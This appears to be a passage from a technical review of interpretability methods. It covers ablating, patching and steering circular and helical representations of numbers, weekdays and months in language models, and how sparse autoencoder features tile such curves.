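Researchers can also create a nearly dedicated subspace during training. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained small autoencoders to reproduce colours from a four-dimensional state. In one experiment, a penalty drew vivid colours towards the first two dimensions, with labels for only about 0.1 percent of the training examples. The network arranged the hues in a circle in those two dimensions and stored shades of grey in the other two.

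Deleting the two hue dimensions raised the squared error by 0.18 for red, 0.14 for lime, 0.26 for cyan and 0.20 for purple. To two decimal places, the error for black, grey and white did not rise. The deletion therefore removed hue and preserved the brightness of greys, but it changed the brightness of colours. Red, green and blue came out darker, while yellow, cyan and magenta came out brighter. Fraser and Wielopolski attribute this to the geometry of colour, because removing hue moves a pure red towards a dark grey and a pure yellow towards a light one.

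Training a network to represent a concept in one dimension does not by itself keep other concepts out of that dimension. In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski trained a network to place red at one end of a single dimension, and cyan, the opposite colour, settled at the other end. Setting the weights for that dimension to zero raised the error by 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan. They then trained a five-dimensional version with extra penalties that pushed all colours away from the dimension while the labels drew red into it. In the most selective of 60 training runs, the same deletion raised red's error by 0.34 and left cyan's unchanged.

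## Moving a number along the helix instead of deleting its dimensions

Nothing in GPT-J's training kept other features out of the helix's dimensions, so deleting those dimensions is likely to be unselective. A more selective test changes the helix and leaves the rest of the state alone. To design one, we can write the state at the token for *a* as the sum of three parts:

h = C·B(a) + r_in + r_out

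C·B(a) is the point on the fitted curve, r_in is the rest of the state h within the span of C's columns, and r_out is the part of h orthogonal to that span. Ablation subtracts CC†h, which equals C·B(a) + r_in, and leaves only r_out.

r_in can include a constant offset, traces of the earlier text, and parts of the number's properties that the nine functions fail to fit. In the addition prompts that Kantamneni and Tegmark used, the text before *a* never changes, so r_in depends only on *a*.

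### Interventions that separate the curve from the rest

Suppose the helix had only its period-10 circle, so its subspace were a plane. The number 23 is at (−0.31, 0.95) on the circle. If r_in is (0.50, 0.20), the state's coordinates in the plane are (0.19, 1.15). The table gives the coordinates after each intervention, with (−0.10, 0.30) as r_in from another prompt.

| Intervention | Formula | New coordinates |
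|---|---|---|
| Delete the subspace | h − CC†h | (0, 0) |
| Subtract only the curve | h − C·B(23) | (0.50, 0.20) |
| Subtract only r_in | h − r_in | (−0.31, 0.95) |
| Move from 23 to 28 | h + C·(B(28) − B(23)) | (0.81, −0.75) |
| Resample r_in | h − r_in + r_in′ | (−0.41, 1.25) |

If deleting the subspace breaks addition but subtracting only the curve does not, the model does not need the curve. If both break addition, r_in is not enough without the curve. If subtracting only r_in breaks addition, the model needs something in the subspace besides the curve.

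Like zero ablation, both subtractions can also remove a constant offset. To avoid this, the experimenter can replace r_in with its average and subtract C·(B(a) − B̄) instead of C·B(a). Here B̄ is the average of B(a) over the numbers 0 to 99. Each circle completes a whole number of turns in that range, so B̄ is 49.5 followed by eight zeros.

Moving a number along the curve is more informative than subtraction because it predicts a specific wrong answer. On the prompt 23+20=, moving 23 to 28 should change the answer from 43 to 48. If the answer stays at 43, the model is using the number from r_in or r_out, or from another token that has already received a copy. If the answer is neither 43 nor 48, the move may simply have damaged the state. The fitted-curve patch also predicts a specific answer, but it discards r_in and r_out, so it shows only that the curve is sufficient when the rest of the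 state doesn't encode a conflicting number. A successful move shows that the curve determines the answer even when the rest of the state still comes from the old number.

The character-count intervention in Claude 3.5 Haiku had the same form, except that it used differences between average states. Trying both interventions on the same numbers would test the helix formula. If C·(B(a′) − B(a)) changes the answer as reliably as the difference between the average states for a′ and a, the nine functions capture what the later layers use.

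Resampling r_in requires only ordinary subspace patching between two prompts that contain the same number. C·B(a) is the same in both and cancels, so the patch changes r_in alone. The prompts have to differ before the number, and C has to fit the states from both kinds of prompt. If the model still adds correctly, addition doesn't depend on anything in r_in that differs between the prompts. If the model starts giving answers that are not numbers, r_in probably carried part of the instruction to output one.

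An experimenter can also turn one circle and hold the rest of the state fixed:

h + C_T·(B_T(a′) − B_T(a))

where C_T and B_T contain only the columns and functions for period T. Turning the period-2 term by half a turn makes 23 look even without changing anything else. If the parity of the answer flips, later layers take parity from that term. If it does not flip, they may take parity from the period-10 circle, which also determines it. The linear term and the period-100 circle should move together, because their columns overlap.

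### Features that always vary with the number

None of these interventions can separate the curve from a feature that always varies with the number. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, explains why in general terms. If z is the concept of interest and ξ is everything else about the input, the model's state is

x = φ(z) + η(ξ)

where φ(z) traces a curve. The average state for a given z is φ(z) plus the average of η(ξ) for that z. Modell assumes that z and ξ are independent, which makes the second average a constant. Without that assumption, the fitted curve includes whatever part of η changes with z.

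Suppose a researcher fits the helix on text in which every number from 50 to 99 is a price and every smaller number is an age. A feature for prices would then match the "50 or more" flag exactly, and the helix's functions would capture 88 percent of its variance. Moving 32 to 82 along the fitted curve would also insert most of the price feature. Using prompts in which prices and ages both cover the whole range would avoid this problem.

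Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, used prompts of this kind for the days of the week. They took 16-token excerpts of web text, each ending in a weekday, and replaced that weekday with each of the other six. The average of the seven states estimates the part of the context's contribution that is the same for every day. Within the plane of the weekday circle, states for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. Subtracting each context's average reduced the scatter to 0.23. So for weekdays in ordinary text, r_in is large and mostly the same for all seven days.

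Parity and the units digit are harder to separate from the number, because they are functions of it. No prompt can contain a 39 that is even or ends in 2. To find out whether a model uses these properties separately, an experimenter has to create a state in which parts of the helix correspond to different numbers.

### A number that is part 32 and part 39

The following case is a constructed prediction, not an experimental result. Suppose we take the state for 32 in the prompt 32+20= and move it to the positions for 39 on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. We leave the linear term and the period-100 circle at their values for 32.

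| Part of the helix | 32 | 39 | Mixed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term | 32 | 39 | 32 |
| Period 2 (cosine) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) |
| Period 10 | (0.31, 0.95) | (0.81, −0.59) | (0.81, −0.59) |
| Period 100 | (−0.43, 0.90) | (−0.77, 0.64) | (−0.43, 0.90) |

The three short-period circles indicate that the number ends in 9, while the other terms indicate that it is about 32. If later layers treat the helix as a position on a single scale, they should decode it as 29, the number nearest 32 that ends in 9. If they decode the tens and units digits separately, they should get 3 and 9, making 39. With b = 20, the model should answer 49 in the first case and 59 in the second. An answer of 52 would mean that the short-period circles had no influence.

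The two readings differ only when the units digits are more than five apart, which is true of 20 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Two more cases would help interpret the result:

| Size from | Units digit from | Nearest number | Separate digits | Answers with b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 39 | 29 | 39 | 49 or 59 |
| 38 | 31 | 41 | 31 | 61 or 51 |
| 32 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 54 either way |

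The second row checks for a general bias towards low answers, because the nearest number is the higher one. In the third row both readings predict 54, so any other answer would suggest that the intervention had failed. This row also detects a model that reads separate digits but sometimes mistakes the tens digit of 32 for a 2. Such a model would produce 49 in the first row for the wrong reason, but it would also sometimes produce 44 in the third.

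The experimenter should calculate the predictions from the fitted C before running the test. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the columns for longer periods are larger. If the period-100 columns are much larger than the others, the closest point on the fitted curve may be the one for a number such as 31, which does not end in 9.

A useful further test would build the mixed state from 39 instead, moving only the linear term and the period-100 circle to 32. The helix coordinates are the same either way, but r_in and r_out then come from 39. If the answers differ, some information about the number lies outside the fitted curve.

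### Weekday and month circles

The best-known interventions on a circular representation are by Engels and colleagues, who used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". There were 49 weekday prompts (seven days times seven durations) and 144 month prompts (twelve months times twelve durations). Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday prompts and 125 month prompts correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143, and GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10. GPT-2 has circles for days and months too, so having a circle does not mean that a model can calculate with it.

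They reduced the states at the day or month token to five principal components, then trained a linear probe to place each day at its point on a unit circle:

[cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)]

where α numbers the days. For months the divisor is 12. To intervene, they set the two circle coordinates to the point for a different day or month and replaced everything else in the state with its average over the prompts. They did this because the model might keep a second copy of the day elsewhere and fall back on it. In the terms used for the helix, they replaced both r_in and r_out with averages, so the experiment tests whether the circle is enough by itself.

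They ran 49 × 6 = 294 patches for weekdays and 144 × 11 = 1,584 for months, and measured how far each patch shifted the scores from the original answer towards the new one. In the early layers, setting the point on the circle had almost the same effect as patching the whole state from another prompt. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the last token.

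Patching the circle usually worked better than patching all five principal components, but the comparison is uneven. The five-component patch left the rest of the state unchanged, including any second copy of the day, while the circle patch averaged all of that out.

Engels and colleagues also placed the weekday state at points off the circle. They tried 100 angles at each radius from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1, and recorded which day Mistral ranked highest. The top-ranked day depended mainly on the angle, which suggests that later layers use the point's direction, rather than its distance from the centre, to determine the day. Few other interventions vary one coordinate of a representation while holding the other fixed.

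The weekday probe is flexible enough that it might fit a circle well even with the days in random order, which weakens the evidence for a circle in calendar order. The seven average states span only six dimensions once their overall mean is subtracted. If the five principal components varied only with the day, a linear map from them would account for, on average, five sixths of the variance of a randomly ordered circle.

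Engels and colleagues largely avoided this problem in a further experiment, which used a plane they had found in layer 8 of Mistral with a sparse autoencoder. A linear map from a plane would explain only a third of the variance of a random arrangement, so the days must already lie roughly in order there. Interventions in this plane produced an average score difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe, where a more negative number means a stronger shift to the new answer. When they applied both layer-8 probes to layer 6, the autoencoder plane still reached −2.32, while the ordinary probe scored 0.029 and had no useful effect.

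### A ring or seven points

A circle drawn through the seven days of the week also passes through the points between them, which may not represent anything in the model. However, Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift Mistral's state slightly towards the previous day, and "very late" towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time.

Gupta and colleagues tested this by moving states around the ring while keeping everything else in them. They fitted a smooth closed curve σ through the seven average states, and replaced a state h for day s with

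h + σ(u) − c_s

where c_s is the average state for that day and u is the target position on the curve. This is the same kind of move as C·(B(a′) − B(a)), with a different curve.

In Llama-3.1-8B, moving the state in equal steps around the ring at layer 2 barely changed the output near each day but changed it quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the end of the model, the output changed more smoothly. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model treats the ring more like seven separate states than like a continuous circle. They caution that part of the pattern comes from the scores of the weekday tokens themselves, and that days may be unusually discrete because there are only seven.

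They also looked for the time of day on the ring. Clock times shifted the state by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as unrelated phrases such as "very rainy", while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the state up to halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore does use the time of day, but it is represented in another part of the state.

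As prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" became more balanced, states moved towards the centre and kept roughly the same angle, so uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps either. At an even split, the average radius was 21 to 27 percent smaller than for prompts that specified a single day.

The evidence for the number helix has the same gap. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked that numbers left out of the fit land near their expected places, but they tested only whole numbers. Moving a state to C·B(23.5) would show whether the curve between 23 and 24 has any effect of its own. A sudden switch from the answer for 23 to the answer for 24 would not be evidence against the arrangement of the whole numbers, because addition requires only that arrangement.

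### Steering along curves

In 2026 several groups began steering models along curved paths instead of adding a fixed direction. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared curved and straight paths in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They fitted a curve through the average states for each answer at layer 28, then replaced the state with 50 successive points along either the curve or a straight line between the same two endpoints.

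On the way from Tuesday to Friday, the curved path made Wednesday and then Thursday the likeliest answer. Straight paths tended to jump between answers that are not neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by how far its output probabilities strayed from a second curve, fitted to the probabilities that the model produces without intervention:

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
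| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

This is good evidence that a straight line between two answers passes through states the model handles badly, but weaker evidence that the model uses the curve. The curved path from Tuesday to Friday is constructed to pass through the average states for Wednesday and Thursday, so it would produce those answers in order even if the model had only seven separate states.

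They also did the reverse, choosing a smooth sequence of output probabilities and searching for states that would produce it. For weekdays, the states they found followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. The search did not use the curve, although the chosen outputs still had to pass through outputs typical of the answers in between.

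Another of their experiments is closer to turning one circle of the helix. They placed arbitrary words on a 5-by-5 grid, and the model learned which words were neighbours from a long random walk through it. The model's states then formed a curved sheet with two coordinates. Moving along one coordinate changed the column of the predicted word and left its row nearly unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. Every combination of row and column corresponds to a word on the grid, whereas most combinations of positions on the helix's circles correspond to no whole number.

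Modell steered Llama 2-7b's answers about when songs, films and books were released. The intervention added 100·φ(z) to the state at the end of the title, where φ(z) is the point for the target year z on a fitted curve. This made years close to z more likely, with the largest effects at layers 8 and 14 and almost none from layer 20 onwards. The model usually still answered with a year. The intervention did not subtract the point for the original year, so it outweighed the old value instead of replacing it, and may have needed the large multiplier to do so.

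A curved path can also preserve properties that a straight one disturbs. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model's estimate of a normal distribution from a mean of 300 towards 500. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to its original value, while steering in a straight line made the distribution much wider. These methods all need labelled examples to fit the curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by learning a measure of distance between states and following the shortest paths by that measure.

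### The closest tests on numbers

No published study appears to have separated the curve from r_in on the number helix, or to have set some of the helix's circles to one number and the rest to another, though three studies come close.

Feucht and colleagues set the circles that represent a sum at the last token of the prompt in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each period, they trained two probes to read the sine and cosine of the sum, then moved the state to the angle for a target number. They trained the probes on ordinary addition, but the probes also worked on questions about months, weekdays and hours. For example, the sum in "What is four months after March?" is 7, so setting the circles to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

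Feucht and colleagues had to make each circle ten times larger than normal before the target became the most likely answer on average. Results also varied by prompt, with the intervention largely failing on "Three months after January" and mostly succeeding on "Seven months after January". They suggest that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

Unlike the fitted-curve patch, their experiment kept the parts of the state outside the probe directions. But it overwrote everything along those directions, so it did not separate the circles from r_in. It also gave every circle the same target number, so it cannot show whether the model combines the circles into one position or reads each digit separately.

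Kumar and colleagues compared two deletions at the "=" token in GPT-J, Llama and Pythia. Averaging out the whole subspace from which a concept could be read, typically nine dimensions, lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on average. Averaging out only the directions occupied by the best-fitting shape, at most five, lowered it by 7.7 points. The shape's directions therefore account for about 61 percent of the drop in accuracy. As they point out, neither this ablation nor the patching they also tried moves a state along the shape, so anything else in those directions changed too.

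In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) changed one digit of a three-digit sum and tried to keep the others the same. From layer 17 on, the answer depends almost entirely on the state at the last token. To turn 423 into 453, Yan subtracted a direction for a tens digit of 2 and added one for a tens digit of 5. Each direction was the average state for that digit minus the average state for the other digits.

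These edits worked when the directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit, and usually failed when they came from sums with a different one. Rotating the directions to fit the new hundreds digit restored most of the success, while random rotations did not. The success of edits to the units digit depended in the same way on the tens digits of the two numbers.

The helix formula instead predicts that moving from 23 to 24 takes almost exactly the same vector as moving from 63 to 64, because C is the same for every number. Yan studied three-digit sums at the last token rather than the numbers being added, so the result does not contradict the helix in GPT-J. But it does mean that anyone planning to rotate the helix's circles should first fit C separately to numbers in different decades and check that the columns agree.

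## Dividing a subspace into parts with different roles

A researcher can divide the helix's subspace by the periods in a formula, turning one circle at a time. Without a formula, a researcher can divide a subspace by what later layers read from it, or by its sparse autoencoder features. Either division can show that parts of a subspace have different roles, which deleting the whole subspace cannot show.

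### A subspace that controls the answer

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, divided a subspace according to what the output layer reads. They studied Gemma4-12B-it, which accepts text and images, on additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99. Each problem appeared as text or as a picture, so the two operations and two formats gave four conditions.

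They used DAS at layer 43 of 48, at the last token before the answer. For each condition, they trained a subspace of the 3,840-dimensional residual stream so that copying its coordinates from a donor prompt into a base prompt would change the answer to the donor's. They tried 16, 22 and 32 dimensions and chose 22, the smallest number that kept at least 90 percent of the 32-dimensional effect in every condition. Swapping these coordinates made the model write the donor's complete answer in 69 to 86 percent of cases. (Subspaces trained in this way can overstate their role, so these figures need some caution.)

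### The digit the model is about to write

Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time. To choose a digit, its output layer scores all ten by comparing the final state with a vector for each. Raising all ten scores equally does not change which digit ranks highest, so only the differences between the vectors affect the choice, and these differences span nine dimensions.

Juan and colleagues first removed this nine-dimensional digit span from the trained subspace and patched with what was left. For comparison, they removed nine random dimensions instead. The table shows the share of patches that produced the donor's complete answer.

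| Condition | Whole subspace | Without the digit span | Without nine random dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text addition | 0.826 | 0.008 | 0.634 |
| Text subtraction | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.791 |
| Image addition | 0.747 | 0.005 | 0.339 |
| Image subtraction | 0.695 | 0.003 | 0.560 |

They then split the subspace exactly in two. Let the columns of R be an orthonormal basis of the 22 dimensions, and the columns of U a basis of the digit span. The singular value decomposition UᵀR = AΣVᵀ supplies a rotation V, and the columns of RV span the same 22 dimensions, ordered by their overlap with the digit span. Nine of them overlap with it and form the *readout part*, D. The other 13 have no overlap beyond rounding error and form the *latent part*, L. Together the two parts contain everything in the original subspace:

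DDᵀ + LLᵀ = RRᵀ

The readout part may serve purposes besides readout. Only about a tenth of the total squared length of the 22 basis vectors lies in the digit span, and all of that tenth comes from the nine readout directions. On average, this puts about a quarter of each readout direction's squared length in the digit span and leaves three quarters outside it. The latent part has a clearer role, because the output layer cannot use it to choose between digits unless the last few layers convert it first.

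Patching the latent part alone produced the donor's complete answer in only 3.2 to 6.4 percent of cases. This does not show that the latent part is unimportant, because the readout part alone was not enough either. In a test where the donor's first digit differed from the base's, patching the readout part gave the donor's first digit a probability of 94.7 percent, compared with 14.0 percent for the latent part. In a similar test, however, patching the readout part alone produced the donor's complete answer only about 10 percent of the time.

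### One state with two donors

To find out what the latent part does, Juan and colleagues took the two parts from different donors. Suppose the base prompt is 17+14=, and the donors have the answers 52 and 57. The patched state is

h + DDᵀ(h₅₂ − h) + LLᵀ(h₅₇ − h)

The donors have the same first digit but different second digits. When both parts came from the first donor, the model wrote that donor's answer in 79.9 percent of cases. When the latent part came from the second donor, the model wrote the second donor's answer in 69.2 percent of cases and the first donor's in 3.7 percent. The probability of the shared first digit hardly changed (0.963 and 0.965). When the latent part came from an unrelated number, the model wrote the second donor's answer in only 8.9 percent of cases.

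In a further run of 1,536 trials, they supplied the shared first digit and let the model continue without any more editing. The table uses 52 and 57 to stand for all the pairs.

| Readout part from | Latent part from | Probability of 2 next | Probability of 7 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 0.824 | 0.010 |
| 52 | 57 | 0.040 | 0.737 |
| 52 | Base prompt | 0.132 | 0.087 |

With the mismatched donors, the second donor's digit became the model's top choice in 77.6 percent of cases. Juan and colleagues also traced how the edit reached the output. While the model processes the first digit, attention can read what the layers after the edit stored at the previous token. The cosine between the edit's effect along the digit directions and the natural difference between runs that answer 52 and 57 was 0.113 at layer 44, 0.722 at layer 45 and 0.852 in the final layer. Most of the conversion into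 a digit therefore happens between layers 44 and 45.

Juan and colleagues conclude that the latent part keeps the whole number available while the model writes it out. There is good evidence that it *carries* more than the last digit. They fitted a rotation and a scale between two conditions on 80 numbers, then used the latent part to identify which of 20 other numbers a state represented. The identification was correct 75.5 percent of the time. A subspace that held only the last digit could not exceed 50 percent, because 20 numbers have at most ten different last digits.

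The evidence that the model *uses* more than the second digit is weaker. When the readout part came from 52 and the latent part from 67, the result was most often 57 (51.6 percent of cases). The tens digit in the latent part had little influence, perhaps because the model had already written the tens digit by the time it read the latent part.

A second model, Ministral-3-14B, showed the same pattern more weakly. Its 32-dimensional subspaces produced the donor's answer in only 30 to 40 percent of cases. Exchanging the latent part made the second donor's digit the top choice in 38.9 percent of cases, up from 5.3 percent, and again left the first digit almost unchanged.

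### What deleting all 22 dimensions would hide

If Juan and colleagues had simply deleted the 22 dimensions, Gemma would probably have stopped answering correctly. That would have been evidence that the model uses something in the subspace (claim 2), but not that the subspace has two parts that act at different times.

Scoring only the first digit could have added a second mistake. If a researcher deleted each part separately, deleting the readout part would probably damage that score nearly as much as deleting all 22 dimensions, and deleting the latent part would do very little. The researcher might then conclude that the latent part carries the number but that the model ignores it. Scoring the complete answer would avoid this error, but a wrong answer alone would not show which part governs which digit. The donor experiment could show this because each part had its own predicted digit.

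### Fourier directions in Gemma and Llama

Juan and colleagues also tested whether the trained subspace's effect comes from periodic Fourier features like those in the helix. They ranked its directions by how closely each aligned with Fourier directions for the answer, then patched subsets of them. They repeated the test in Llama3.1-8B with a 16-dimensional subspace.

| | Gemma4-12B-it | Llama3.1-8B |
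|---|---|---|
| Effect of the 11 most aligned directions | 23% | 84% |
| Effect of the remaining directions | 7% (11 directions) | Little (5 directions) |
| Share of the 11 directions' squared length in the Fourier subspace | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| Success of steering the Fourier directions themselves | About 5% | 52% |

The first row favours Llama because it compares half of Gemma's directions with more than two thirds of Llama's. The row also does not show that Fourier features account for 84 percent of the effect in Llama, because even in that model the 11 directions lie mostly outside the Fourier subspace. The steering result is more direct, and the gap between the models is still large. Llama's 52 percent also fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that changing this model's Fourier features can change its sums.

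By layer 38, Gemma's states for different answers form a clear circle ordered by last digit. But moving states along the Fourier directions produced the intended answer about as often as chance, at every layer and position that Juan and colleagues tried. A circle in a plot of a new model's states therefore does not show that the model uses the circle to add.

This does not refute the helix in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the helix at the tokens for the numbers being added, whereas Juan and colleagues patched the state just before the answer. Gemma may still use a helix earlier in the calculation. But extending the helix claim to Gemma would require fitting the curve and patching it there. The fitting would need some adaptation because Gemma splits 23 into two digits, whereas GPT-J, Pythia and Llama each have a single token for it. That difference may also help explain why Gemma's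 answer depends on so many other directions, although the models differ in many other ways.

Directions may not carry over between input formats, even within one model. When Juan and colleagues trained a subspace on text or images and reused it in the other format for the same operation, it recovered on average 53.2 percent of the effect. Rotating and rescaling the inserted change raised this to 91.4 percent. So the arrangement of numbers is similar in the two formats, but deleting the text subspace during an image problem would miss much of what the model uses.

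### How sparse features tile a curve

Sparse autoencoders are another way to divide a subspace, and using them does not require knowing what later layers read. They might separate co-located structures into different features, but they can also split a single curve across many features.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. Two features at right angles would describe every point exactly if they could take both positive and negative values, but features in these autoencoders cannot be negative. When the autoencoders had 4, 8 or 24 features, each feature was active along one arc, and together the arcs covered the circle, a pattern known as *tiling*.

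Training rewards tiling because it penalises the total activation of the features. Take n features spaced evenly around a circle of radius one, and a point midway between two of them. Rebuilding the point exactly from those two takes a total activation of

1/cos(π/n)

which is 1.41 for 4 features, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. Finer tiles are cheaper, though by less and less. Tiling is not inevitable, however. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as GPT-2's weekday states do, the autoencoders of Michaud and colleagues did not tile the shape.

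Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes for a curve that lies in a k-dimensional subspace:

- In *capture*, the same k or fewer features are enough to rebuild every point on the curve.
- In *shattering*, nearly separate sets of features cover different stretches of it.
- In *dilution*, many redundant features overlap along the curve, and no small group accounts for all of it.

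Five types of sparse autoencoder trained on layer 19 of Llama3.1-8B mostly showed dilution. Rebuilding the curves for concepts such as years, days and colours took far more features than the curves have dimensions. Different features responded most strongly to different days of the week. For years, some features responded to the last digit, becoming active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

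Gurnee and colleagues found similar tiling in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where families of sparse features cover different ranges of the character count. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested four kinds of ordered quantity in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B and found tiling only in some cases. The models represented a quantity as a tiled curve when they could compute it from the token itself, but the representations were higher-dimensional or incoherent when the models had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning.

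### Ablating one feature

If a feature has activation z and direction d, of length one, ablating the feature gives

h − zd

whereas deleting its direction gives

h − ddᵀh

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) defines feature ablation as subtracting exactly what a feature contributes to the state. Deleting the feature's direction d also subtracts whatever other features contribute along d, and it changes the state even where the feature is inactive.

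Suppose ten features tile the period-10 circle, one for each last digit. The table shows the position in the circle's plane after each of three interventions.

| Intervention | 23 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.31, 0.95) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (0.31, −0.95) |
| Ablate the feature for 3 | (0, 0) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (0.31, −0.95) |
| Delete that feature's direction | (0, 0) | (−0.56, −0.18) | (0, 0) |
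| Delete the plane | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Ablating the feature removes one value of the last digit and leaves the other nine in place. If addition then fails for 23 but not for 24, the model needs the signal for a final 3, but this result gives little evidence about whether it needs the circle. Deleting the feature's direction is harder to interpret, since it also erases the last digit of 28 and moves the last digit of 24 to halfway between the angles for 5 and 6.

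In practice, the features that tile a curve overlap, so ablating one may have hardly any effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, reports that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to. Other features can carry the same information, so the paper adds and subtracts feature directions instead. But Bhalla and colleagues point out that pushing a state along one tile's direction takes it off the curve. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that changing a single feature tied to a fact can shift the model's output in several directions at once.

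### Steering four labelled concepts

Mueller and colleagues found that steering one feature often changes several concepts. They also measured how widely each concept was spread over features and how large the side effects were. They generated their 382,884 training sentences from a grammar, so they could control how often particular labels occurred together. For example, if most of the positive sentences are about science, a sparse autoencoder trained on them might learn one feature for both properties.

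Each concept was spread over many features. Mueller and colleagues measured this by training classifiers that could use only a limited number of features. For most types of autoencoder, the classifiers kept improving up to around ten features, and for the simplest type they were still improving at 50.

They then chose the feature with the largest estimated effect on each concept value, such as positive sentiment, and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. Their selectivity score divides the change in the target's log-probability by the sum of the changes for all values of the other concepts. With the simplest autoencoders and almost uncorrelated concepts, the average score was 0.30 in Pythia-70M and 0.25 in Gemma-2-2B. A score of 0.25 means the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. A feature that changed every value equally would score between 0.1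 and 0.2, so these features were only slightly selective.

The best individual features scored 0.89 and 1.16, so some concepts were much easier to isolate than others. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the sum of the side effects from steering each one alone predicted the combined side effects almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00.

Setting a feature to five times its maximum is a severe intervention, and some of the side effects may occur because the later layers receive activations they never normally receive. The scores are a good reason for caution about steering with single features, but they may overstate how entangled the features are at ordinary strengths.

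### Erasing a concept feature by feature

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested removal instead of steering on Gemma-2-2B and an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They used five classification tasks, including parts of speech and news topics. They tried to make each model fail on one class, such as nouns, without harming the others, by editing either sparse features or individual entries of the model's state.

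*Full masking* sets the features most active for the target class to zero. The other methods only weaken features. AURA reduces each feature by a fixed factor that depends on how well the feature distinguishes the target class. APP estimates the probability that each activation came from the target class and reduces the activation by that proportion. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for Gemma and one of its larger sparse autoencoders.

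| Task and method | Entries: target | Entries: others | Features: target | Features: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, full masking | 71.0 | 59.4 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| Parts of speech, AURA | 12.8 | 6.5 | 61.5 | 20.9 |
| Parts of speech, APP | 27.6 | 5.1 | 58.1 | 27.8 |
| News topics, full masking | 28.4 | 18.7 | 67.4 | 7.1 |
| News topics, AURA | 15.1 | 3.9 | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| News topics, APP | 35.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 2.2 |

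For parts of speech, fully masking sparse features hurt the other classes exactly as much as the target. The same happened with all four Gemma autoencoders tested, which suggests the model stopped giving any correct labels. Shared features are a likely cause, since about 18 percent of the most active features in a smaller autoencoder were common to all four parts of speech. For news topics, full masking was much more selective.

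In all the Gemma comparisons combined, sparse features gave better selectivity than the model's own entries in 40 of 40 cases with AURA and 38 of 40 with APP, but in only 19 of 40 with full masking. The gain therefore depended both on which features Fereidouni and colleagues chose and on how strongly they reduced each one.

Two aspects of the study's design limit what it can show about subspace ablation. First, single entries are a weak baseline because concepts generally lie along directions that mix many entries. The study did not compare sparse features with a subspace fitted to the concept. Second, it edited the state after the last layer, at the token where the model gives its label. Only the output layer uses the state after that point, so the experiment could not detect information like Gemma's latent part, which later tokens use.

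### Separate structures or pieces of one structure

The sparse features for years in Llama partly separate the last digit from the decade. If the features at number tokens divide in the same way, an experimenter could ablate all the last-digit features and leave the number's approximate size intact, whereas deleting the helix's whole subspace removes both the last digit and the approximate size.

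But an individual feature more often captures part of a structure than all of it. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this also explains why autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, since a curve can be divided into pieces in many ways. A result about one feature may therefore depend partly on how a particular training run divided the curve.

One remedy is to ablate a whole group of tiles, which requires knowing which features belong together. Grouping features by similar direction is unreliable, because tiles on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped features by which ones are active together and which exclude one another. This recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. They still describe it as a workaround, because features that respond to several things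 make the groups less distinct.

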